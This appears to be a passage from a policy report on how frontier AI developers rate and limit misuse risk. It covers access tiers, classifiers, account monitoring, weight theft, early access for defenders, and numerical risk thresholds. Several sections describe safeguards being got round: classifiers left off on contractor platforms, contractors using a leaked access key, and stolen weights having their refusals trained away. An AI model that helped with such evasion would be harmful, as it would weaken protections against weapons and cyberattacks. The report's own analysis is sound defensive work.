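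The accuracy of the CB-2 finding matters more for Mythos than for Fable. If the finding is wrong, Fable's classifiers may still stop an attacker, while Mythos depends more on Anthropic's choice of customers. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the next version, points out that most of the evidence for that version's CB-2 rating comes from tests run by people.

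The last row of the table is odd because Anthropic restricted Mythos mainly for its hacking ability, yet the company's policy has no threshold for that ability. Anthropic made its most important access decision outside its own rating system. The decision looks sensible, but outsiders can't use the policy to predict when Anthropic would restrict another model for the same reason.

### OpenAI's limits on Astra

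OpenAI also released one model with different limits for different users, but under a single name. After it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, it said that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. On 3 September it began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to add paying ChatGPT users and outside software developers within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Through its Daybreak programme, OpenAI plans to give more people access and loosen the cyber safeguards.

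Astra's Critical rating therefore applies to several versions that pose quite different threats. Someone who reads that Astra can break into a web browser may not realise that the version in ChatGPT should refuse to try. Anthropic's two names make the difference between versions easier to follow.

Daybreak could also raise the threat without changing Astra's rating. If OpenAI admits ten times as many organisations, Astra will still be rated Critical, but more people will be able to use its full abilities. OpenAI could show this by publishing how many organisations have each kind of access and what it checks before admitting them.

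### Classifiers, identity checks and account monitoring

A developer that sells one model to many people needs a way to decide who gets which answers. Anthropic's October 2024 plan for its ASL-3 protections combines several methods.

Classifiers work on single exchanges. One kind checks the user's request. Another checks the model's answer, which helps when a harmless-looking question leads to a dangerous reply. Anthropic planned for the second kind to update its score as the model generates an answer, so that it can stop the answer partway through.

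Because attackers are rare, most of the people a classifier flags will be innocent. Suppose a million people a year ask a model about biology and ten of them are attackers. If the classifier flags nine of the ten attackers and 1% of everyone else, it also flags about 10,000 innocent people. It may be acceptable to refuse those people an answer, but it would not be acceptable to ban them all.

Anthropic therefore also planned a slower check. A cheap model would scan finished conversations and pass the suspicious ones to a more capable model. In the example, if this check kept eight of the nine attackers and only 1% of the innocent people, about 100 innocent people would remain, few enough for staff to review.

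Account monitoring looks for patterns across many requests, because someone who spends several weeks developing a weapon or attacking a company's network may never send a message that looks harmful by itself. For this reason, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. It says it has caught several attacks only by comparing many requests. The change disadvantages customers who had chosen Anthropic because it kept none of their data.

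A developer can use identity checks to find out who is asking, which can be a reason to loosen safeguards or a warning sign. Under the 2024 plan, Anthropic could loosen safeguards for a customer after assessing how trustworthy the customer was and how beneficial its work would be. Leong describes a case from May 2026 in which a user affiliated with a military research institute asked for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The affiliation made the request more worrying, and a developer can't always learn a user's affiliation from the text of a request.

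A developer can restrict a suspicious account without banning it. Anthropic banned some accounts but limited other suspicious ones to older, weaker models such as Claude Sonnet 4. This keeps a possible attacker from using the strongest models while still giving an innocent scientist some access.

There is some evidence that the controls on the strongest models work. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse of the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models from December 2025 to August 2026. The only case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class was illicit distillation. But Fable 5 had been out for only about three months by the end of that period, and Mowshowitz says relatively few people have adopted it. The report also can't include misuse that Anthropic didn't notice.

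Outside testing is less reassuring. Mowshowitz reads the August risk report as showing that the UK AI Security Institute is much better at finding new ways past Anthropic's classifiers than the company's other sources are. He also suspects that anyone who gets past the classifiers may well have found a place where the classifiers weren't running.

### A rating that changed while the model stayed the same

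Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, describes a large failure of this kind. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, often with checks that couldn't have stopped "even CB-1 threat actors". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the report's main passages.

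A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the classifiers and the log of what they would have flagged, so nobody reviewed suspicious conversations at the time.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed on the platforms in that period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 of the others came from deliberate safety testing, which left 62. Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen safety-testing transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either good or bad purposes. The result is fairly reassuring, but the search could find only what Sonnet 5 recognised as dangerous.

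Anthropic then corrected its February 2026 rating for this area, which covers known chemical and biological weapons. It had rated the risk from its models "very low" and now says it was "low". The models' ability to help with a weapon hadn't changed, but Anthropic had learned that far more people could use them without biological classifiers than it had assumed. In the February report, it had listed access controls among its protections but hadn't considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk.

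A risk rating can therefore depend on access and on what the developer knows, as well as on the model. The classifiers were already off when Anthropic rated the risk "very low", so the correction made the rating more accurate but didn't reflect any new danger.

The size of the change is harder to interpret. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it also says the discovery makes it more likely that similar gaps exist. The higher rating therefore seems to reflect lower confidence in the controls more than any harm from this failure. That is a good reason to raise a rating, because a developer that takes eleven months to find one gap should be less sure that its other controls work.

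The case also makes it less clear what should count as "internal use". Contractors who help to develop a model may formally be insiders, but giving access to 50,000 people whom the developer hasn't vetted is closer to a small public release.

### Stolen weights

Classifiers, identity checks and account monitoring work only when the model runs on computers the developer controls. A thief who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere without these safeguards and train away its refusals, as anyone can with an open-weight model, and the developer can't get the copy back.

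RAND defines five security levels for protecting model weights by the attackers each level should withstand. Level 1 should withstand amateurs, level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

Google recommends "Security Level 2+" for its misuse thresholds. The measures it adds to RAND's level 2 could include background checks, staff dedicated to insider threats, mock attacks that imitate skilled intruders, and a team that can respond at any hour.

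Google's reasoning is different for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for cyberattacks. Stolen weights could do great damage if used for these weapons, because some of them are so hard to defend against. But the attackers who would gain most from the model have low to medium resources, so Google doesn't expect them to be capable of a sophisticated theft. Well-resourced states might want the weights for cyberattacks, but Google still thinks stronger security probably isn't worth the harm to innovation, because defenders could use AI to protect themselves after a theft.

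The argument about weapons has a weakness, which is that the person who steals a model doesn't have to be the person who uses it. A skilled criminal group could steal the weights and sell or publish them, and a poorly funded attacker could then download them. The right security level therefore depends on the most capable thief who might share the model. Google mentions leaks as a danger, but it justifies stopping at 2+ by considering only whether the eventual attacker could steal the model.

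Google also says its recommendations will work only if the whole field follows them. It may accept weaker security if similar models are already public with less protection, or if it decides that the benefits of open weights outweigh the risks.

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections aim to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders, or states that use new methods of attack. Anthropic says no frontier developer can currently stop such states. These limits matter most for CB-2, which concerns well-funded teams with scientific training. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Those states are among the attackers that Mythos 5 could help most if it had no safeguards, and among those best able to steal it.

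Some protections work by making theft slow enough to notice. Anthropic's May 2025 report on ASL-3 describes limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve certain actions. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and the network allows only 10 megabytes a second to leave, copying them would take about 56 hours, which gives the security team more than two days to spot the transfer. At a hundred times that speed, copying them would take about half an hour.

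Tighter access can also increase the incentive to steal a model's weights. Anthropic expects this to happen as developers check identities more carefully and make distillation harder, because attackers then have fewer other ways to reach the model's full abilities. A developer that restricts access should therefore strengthen its security at the same time.

### Giving defenders access first

A developer can restrict access to a model so that people who protect software or public health can use it before potential attackers can. Policy researchers call this approach differential access. In the earlier invented example of a program with 100 serious flaws, attackers found 20 when both sides had a capable model and 4 when only the maintainers had it.

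That advantage takes time to build. Suppose the maintainers of the same program can use the model to fix 20 flaws a month, up to a total of 60, and that attackers find half of the flaws that remain when they get the model.

| Head start for the maintainers | Flaws fixed | Flaws attackers find |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 |
| One month | 20 | 40 |
| Two months | 40 | 30 |
| Three months | 60 | 20 |

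Each month of head start keeps ten flaws from attackers, but only if the maintainers can fix flaws as fast as they are found. The Next Web reports that Project Glasswing found 10,000 critical flaws in a month. Someone has to write and test a fix for each one, and then everyone who uses the software has to install it. If there aren't enough people to do this work, the developer could help more by paying for repairs than by inviting more people to look for flaws.

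The case for giving defenders a head start is weaker in biology. A software company can release a fix in days, but a vaccine normally takes far longer to develop, test and manufacture. Defenders would need a head start of years, and few developers could stay ahead of competitors for that long. Early access could still help with narrower tasks, such as improving the screening of synthetic DNA orders.

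One objection is that people can get around access restrictions. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors had obtained an access key that let them use Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, outside their assigned work. They had this access for about two weeks, without biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day, and nobody took the model's weights.

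The risk also grows with the number of organisations. If each has an independent 1% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 39% with 50 organisations and more than 99% with 500. A leaked account does much less lasting damage than stolen weights, because the developer can close it. This favours giving partners access through the developer's own servers instead of sending them the weights.

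Another objection is that the developer decides who counts as a defender. It can easily vet a large security company, but a volunteer who maintains widely used software from home may have no institution to vouch for them. Hospitals and small water companies may be invited but have nobody who can use the model. The chosen companies also gain a commercial advantage over their competitors.

A developer could avoid some of this unfairness by publishing its criteria, letting people appeal, and giving priority to those whose work protects many others, such as the suppliers of common software. For organisations without the right staff, such as some hospitals, it could run the model itself and send them a list of flaws to fix. None of this would help a biologist whose legitimate questions Fable refuses and who doesn't qualify for an exemption.

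Rivals can also end the head start by releasing a similar model to everyone. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives the personal opinion, without supporting test results, that this has already happened and that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 is as capable as Mythos 5. If that is right, restricting Mythos mostly inconveniences people who follow the rules. If GLM 5.3 is several months behind, the restriction still gives defenders that long to prepare, and they should start with systems that are slow to update, such as hospital equipment and power stations.

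## How do vulnerability and consequences turn a threat rating into a risk rating?

A threat rating becomes a risk rating once someone has estimated how likely an attack is to work and how much harm it would do. The first section's invented attack had 0.2 attempts a year, a 5% chance of success and 1,000 deaths per success, which gives 10 expected deaths a year. Suppose a new AI model makes the attack look easier and attempts double. The effect on the risk depends on what everyone else does:

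| | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 10 |
| With the model | 0.4 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 20 |
| With the model and better defences | 0.4 | 0.025 | 1,000 | 10 |
| With the model and weaker defences | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 40 |
| With the model and better medical care | 0.4 | 0.05 | 500 | 10 |

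The threat is the same in the last four rows, but the expected deaths range from 10 to 40. In the third row, the threat has doubled since the model came out, but the risk hasn't changed. A developer that reports only the threat would rate all four situations the same.

### Defences outside the developer's control

Many of the things that can make an attack fail are controlled by people other than the AI developer. For example, someone trying to make a biological weapon may need to buy synthetic DNA, and sellers can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. By refusing an order, a seller can stop an attacker even if the attacker has perfect instructions.

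Screening DNA orders works only if attackers can't avoid it. Suppose companies with 80% of the market screen their orders and catch 90% of the dangerous ones. An attacker who picks a supplier at random gets the DNA 28% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), but one who goes straight to a company that doesn't screen gets it every time. The few companies that don't screen therefore matter more than their market share suggests.

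Software has a similar weak point, because a fix for a flaw protects only the machines whose owners install it. If owners install the fix on 95% of 10,000 affected machines, the other 500 are still open to attack, and an attacker with a capable model may be able to find and break into all of them.

Public health mostly lowers the consequence, and for an infectious disease, a moderate improvement can lower it a lot. If each infected person infects two others, one case leads to about 1,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection (2¹⁰). If testing and isolation cut that number to 1.2, the tenth round has about six. The same model could therefore pose very different risks in two countries, so a company that sells its model worldwide can't assume that every country has good public health.

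*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment by Heiding and colleagues that tested both phishing attacks and defences against them. Automated, personalised phishing emails got 54% of recipients to click, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly identified 97.25% of the phishing emails and flagged no harmless ones.

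Taken at face value, these figures mean that 1,000 ordinary phishing emails get 120 clicks and 1,000 AI-written ones get 540. If a filter as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet checks all the AI-written emails first, about 28 get through and 15 people click, so the attackers do worse than before even though their emails are much better. But if too few people have the filter and it checks less than 80% of the emails, the AI-written ones still get more clicks than the ordinary ones did with no filter. Attackers would also try to get round the filter, and Jackson and colleagues point out that many AI defences are expensive to run and fairly easy to fool.

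### Google's case for lighter cyber security

Google considers expected defences when deciding how well to protect its own models. It recommends only its level 2+ for a model that is very good at cyberattacks, even though states might want to steal the model, because it expects "automated cyber-defense and social adaptation" to limit the damage. Google doesn't explain social adaptation, but an example might be staff learning to confirm every payment request by phone.

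The threat is high, but Google expects the vulnerability to fall, so the risk is lower than the threat alone would imply. Google assumes the opposite for some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For a model that could fully automate AI research, it considers the possibility that no effective defence exists, and recommends level 4 even though this may substantially hinder innovation.

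This is a sensible way to reason about security, but it depends on how quickly defenders adapt. Suppose criminals make 100 attacks a month and a stolen model raises their success rate from 5% to 15% until defenders adapt. That adds 10 successful attacks if adapting takes a month and 120 if it takes a year. Google gives no estimate of the delay. It could also differ widely between a bank and a small hospital, so an average would hide the worst cases.

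### How much harm counts

Before a developer can rate a risk, it has to decide how bad an outcome must be to belong in its framework at all. The frameworks give very different answers:

| Framework | Harm that counts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's governance framework | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage or losses from a single incident |
| xAI's framework (August 2025) | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
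| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Meta's framework | "Large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible" effects, with no figure |
| Google's framework | "Severe" harm, or "significant" harm for a Tracked level, with no figures |

OpenAI's two cut-offs differ because the governance framework exists to satisfy laws, and the lower cut-off is close to the one in California's law. Jackson and colleagues report the figure for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which applies it to weapons of mass destruction and terrorist cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

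The choice of cut-off decides which attacks a developer has to consider. These are five invented ones:

| Attack | OpenAI's governance framework | xAI | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning that kills 30 people | No | No | No |
| Chemical attack that kills 80 | Yes | No | No |
| Attack that kills 1,000 | Yes | Yes | Only if it also gravely injures many others |
| Cyberattack on a power grid that costs $5 billion | Yes | Yes | No |
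| Epidemic that kills 50,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

This section's running example uses the third attack. OpenAI would count it under one of its frameworks but might exclude it from the other, regardless of the number of attempts.

A cut-off for each incident can also miss a large total. The second attack in the first section killed one person per success and caused 10 expected deaths a year, from 20 attempts with a 50% chance of success. If a model raised the number of attempts to 100, the attack would cause 50 expected deaths a year, more than the 1,000-death attack causes in any row of the table at the start of this section. None of the numerical cut-offs would count it, because no single incident is large enough. A fraud that takes $2,000 from each of a million people costs $2 billion, but it isn't obvious whether to count it as one incident or a million.

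Meta uses four criteria instead of a number. The outcome must pass the "net new" test described earlier and be plausible, catastrophic, and "instantaneous or irremediable". To be plausible, it must have a causal path that Meta can describe and simulate. The last criterion means that the harm is immediate, or that nobody can feasibly prevent it once the attack has happened.

Under the last criterion, Meta considers society's defences before it rates anything. It could leave a slow disease with a cheap and effective treatment off its list of catastrophic outcomes, even if a model made the disease much easier to spread. Meta uses other safety processes for harms that build up gradually or can be partly repaired. Mass fraud is still on the list, although fraud usually builds up gradually and banks can sometimes recover the money.

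Developers need some cut-off because police, courts and insurers already deal with common crimes, and a framework that covered every possible harm would leave less time for the catastrophes nobody else is preparing for. A numerical cut-off is better than a word like "severe" because an outsider can check whether the developer left something out. Adding a second number for the total harm in a year would be better still.

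A lower death-toll cut-off doesn't necessarily produce a stricter rating. OpenAI defines Tier 2 and High almost identically in biology, although the minimum death toll is dozens of times higher for High. OpenAI seems to use these figures to decide which dangers to study, while a model's level depends on whether a novice could make a known threat.

### Google's five factors

Once Google has decided that a model reaches a misuse level and has added safeguards, it estimates the residual risk. Its framework lists five factors that the estimate could take into account:

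| Factor | Part of the calculation it affects |
|---|---|
| How well the safeguards work in tests | Threat or vulnerability, depending on when an "attempt" begins |
| How likely and how harmful misuse would be, whether the model could become more capable later, and whether people could get round the safeguards | Threat, vulnerability and consequence |
| How widely Google offers the model | Threat |
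| What other public models can do and how well their safeguards work | The baseline for the comparison |
| How often similar misuse has happened and how bad it was | Threat and consequence |

DNA screening, software fixes and hospitals aren't on the list. They affect how likely and how harmful misuse would be, so they can enter the estimate only through the second factor. The omission is odd because Google relies on outside defences when it chooses how much security a model needs.

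The second factor can also make an estimate go out of date. People may build tools around a model that make it more useful to attackers, or find a new way past the safeguards. Google says it may update its estimates after release in response to incidents and other evidence.

The fifth factor works well for common crimes and badly for rare ones. If records show few attempts at a type of misuse, Google says the safeguards "would not have to be so strong". That is reasonable for fraud, because there are many cases to count. But a short record without a biological attack is weak evidence that the risk is low, as the section on evidence explained. Strong safeguards may also be the reason there were few attempts, in which case weakening them would lead to more.

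An internal governance body at Google accepts a release if the evidence suggests that safeguards have reduced the "increase in likelihood of harm" to an acceptable level. Google has no formula for combining the factors and no numerical limit on the result, and it acknowledges that the decision often involves subjective judgment. It also says that safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". The increase in likelihood isn't enough to determine whether a risk is acceptable. In the running example, the model raises the rate of successful attacks from one a century to two. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether a successful attack kills a thousand people or a million, and on the model's benefits.

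OpenAI has no numerical limit on residual risk either, but it has a useful extra requirement to record why it accepts a model's risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons might stop being valid. In the running example, those conditions could be attempts rising above 0.4 a year or a large DNA supplier ending its screening of orders. If OpenAI published the conditions, people outside the company could tell when one had been met.

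### When a rival has already released a similar model

Google's fourth and most controversial factor is whether another public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. If so, Google reasons that its own release is less likely to increase the risk by much, because attackers could already use the other model.

As noted earlier, this can be correct for each release and still lead to a bad result if every developer relies on it. In the first section's example, there were 10 expected deaths a year without any model, 20 with a model that had no safeguards, and 12 with a model that had them. Suppose that two developers, A and B, each have an equally capable model and that attackers use whichever one refuses less. These are the expected deaths a year:

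| | B adds safeguards | B adds none |
|---|---|---|
| A adds safeguards | 12 | 20 |
| A adds none | 20 | 20 |

Safeguards save no one unless both A and B add them. If neither does, each can truthfully say that its own lack of safeguards adds no deaths, but together they cause eight more deaths a year than if both had added safeguards.

Whether safeguards seem worth their cost therefore depends heavily on what each developer expects the other to do. If A thinks B will add safeguards, A's own safeguards save eight lives a year and are probably worth the cost. If A thinks B won't, they look like a waste of money. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, object to counting the models that competitors are expected to release because each company could then behave recklessly partly in the expectation that the others will.

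Microsoft has the same problem because it considers how much its model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* objects that this makes Microsoft's risk assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate. Jackson and colleagues worry that comparing each model with the last generation of AI can gradually make an intolerable risk seem normal.

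The companies also use different baselines. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that most mature safety-critical industries judge risk against a stable baseline. Competition gives AI developers a reason to measure risk against their rivals' models instead. A developer could pick whichever comparison makes its own release look safest.

The argument from rival models is strongest when the other model's weights are public, because nobody can take them back. It is much weaker when the rival runs its model on its own servers, since the rival could later add safeguards or withdraw the model. The argument also requires the two models to be equally good at the task an attacker needs help with.

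A developer could reasonably limit the argument to models whose weights are already public and that it has tested on the same dangerous tasks. It should also publish both the total risk and the part its release adds. A ceiling on total risk would stop the slow increase, but one reckless release could push the total over the ceiling, and careful developers would then have to hold back models that add almost no risk. A ceiling makes more sense as a rule for the whole industry, which probably requires a regulator.

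### Putting numbers on the steps

A few developers have used numbers in their cyber thresholds. One of Magic's criteria is that its model makes discovering new software flaws or breaking into critical infrastructure at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker. OpenAI's 2023 framework suggested that a model could be high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key hacking tasks, but the company later dropped this measure. Both numbers describe how much a model helps, so neither estimates risk.

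Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose using Bayesian networks to estimate the risk. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, with arrows from each fact to the ones it influences. Each fact has a set of probabilities that depend on the facts pointing to it. When new evidence changes one probability, a computer updates the others.

A small hypothetical network has three variables: whether a model is capable enough to help with an attack, whether the target has installed the latest patches, and whether the attack succeeds. With a capable enough model, the attack succeeds 5% of the time against a patched target and 20% of the time against an unpatched one. With a weaker model, the figures are 2% and 8%.

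| | Chance the model is good enough | Chance the target has the fixes | Chance the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 30% | 60% | 6.4% |
| After the model does well in a test | 90% | 60% | 10.3% |
| After more targets install the fixes | 90% | 90% | 6.1% |

The test result raises the estimated risk by more than half, and the fixes bring it back to about where it started. Investigators can also use the network to reason backwards from an outcome. If they learned only that an attack had succeeded, the estimated probability that the model was good enough would rise from 30% to 52%.

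Jackson and colleagues apply the method to phishing. The facts they list include how convincing the messages are, who sends them, how often filters catch them and how quickly defenders adapt. They collect evidence that could supply the probabilities, but they offer the method as a starting point and don't propose a definitive threshold.

Their evidence shows why the probabilities are hard to estimate. The Anti-Phishing Working Group counted about 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, roughly four times as many as in the same quarter of 2020. AI may have contributed to the increase, but the count can't show how much, because the period includes more than two years before ChatGPT's release and criminals had other reasons to send more messages.

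Other numbers would have to come from experts, who often disagree, or from security companies, which may exaggerate a threat to sell protection against it. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking a network against events that weren't used to build it. For example, researchers could give it only the information available before the GTG-1002 espionage campaign and see whether it predicted anything similar.

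SaferAI, a French non-profit that studies AI risk management, has gone further towards actual estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), by Barrett and colleagues, models nine different cyberattacks. For each one, the researchers first estimate the risk without AI. They divide the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, then estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. In this report's formula, the first two make up threat, the third is vulnerability and the fourth is consequences.

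The changes depend on how well an AI model does on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Barrett and colleagues used the Delphi method to have human experts estimate what a given score would mean for each step. In this method, experts give their estimates separately, see one another's reasoning and then revise. Barrett and colleagues also had language models play experts with different backgrounds. They then drew values at random from the estimates many times to get a range of possible results.

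They found that AI generally made attacks more effective, faster and able to reach more targets, though the main effect varied by type of attack. The direction of these effects is more reliable than the exact amounts, which depend on people's guesses about what a benchmark score means in practice. The simulated experts are also a weak check on the human ones. Language models learn from much of the same text, so agreement among ten of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent specialists.

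According to Jackson and colleagues, Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that such networks often treat each step as either a success or a failure. This leaves out partial successes, such as a thief getting half the files, and ways one step can affect another.

One measure is the proportional increase in expected harm, which can be easier to estimate than the number of deaths or dollars lost. If a model doubles the number of attempts and nothing else changes, expected harm doubles, whether it started at 1 death a year or 100. But Koessler and colleagues recommend stating the increase in absolute terms, because a proportion doesn't show which risk matters more. For example, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would matter far more than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, because heart attacks kill so many more people.

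### From an acceptable risk to a capability threshold

Even a rough risk estimate can help a developer decide where to set its capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, recommend starting with a risk threshold, which limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. The developer then works out the steps by which a model's abilities could lead to that harm, and sets the capability threshold at the abilities that would push the risk over the limit.

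In the running example, suppose the limit is that a model may add no more than 5 expected deaths a year. The 5% chance of success came from multiplying the chances of completing three steps: planning (0.5), obtaining the materials (0.5), and production and release (0.2). If the model helps only with planning and attempts stay at 0.2 a year, it reaches the limit when it raises the chance of completing the planning step to 0.75, because expected deaths then rise from 10 to 15 a year. The capability threshold is therefore the level at which attackers who use the model get a workable plan three times out of four.

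Suppose better screening halves the chance of obtaining the materials, from 0.5 to 0.25. Expected deaths without the model fall to 5, and even a model that made planning certain to succeed would raise them only to 10. That is an increase of exactly 5, so better planning alone could not exceed the limit. If the model also doubled the number of attempts, it would exceed the limit with or without the better screening. A developer that sets a capability threshold this way has to update it when defences or attackers change, or its safeguards could become too weak or needlessly strict.

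Other industries have set risk thresholds for decades. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely shouldn't exceed one in a billion per hour of flight. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the accepted probability ranges from one in a million to one in a hundred billion a year, depending on the industry and country. That is a hundred-thousandfold difference, so there is no standard threshold for AI companies to copy.

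Even the most lenient of those figures would be almost impossible to check for an AI model. The running example starts with one successful attack a century that kills 1,000 people. A model that added a one-in-a-million chance of such an attack each year would raise that rate by 0.01%. The laboratory trial with 153 novices described earlier could easily have missed an increase from 7% to 12% in the share who finished the work, so no similar trial could detect a 0.01% increase.

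Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in setting a limit anyway. It can use the same unit for cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a company doesn't spend heavily on reducing one danger while ignoring a bigger one. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, once a model is ready to sell, that whatever risk it poses must be acceptable. But Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk estimates inform decisions without determining them, because the estimates are still unreliable.

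A limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors estimate each step, so that nobody can adjust their answer to get a particular total. Regulators could also check the results or make their own estimates. Neither companies nor governments have enough information to estimate the risk alone, because companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers and about weaknesses in society's defences.
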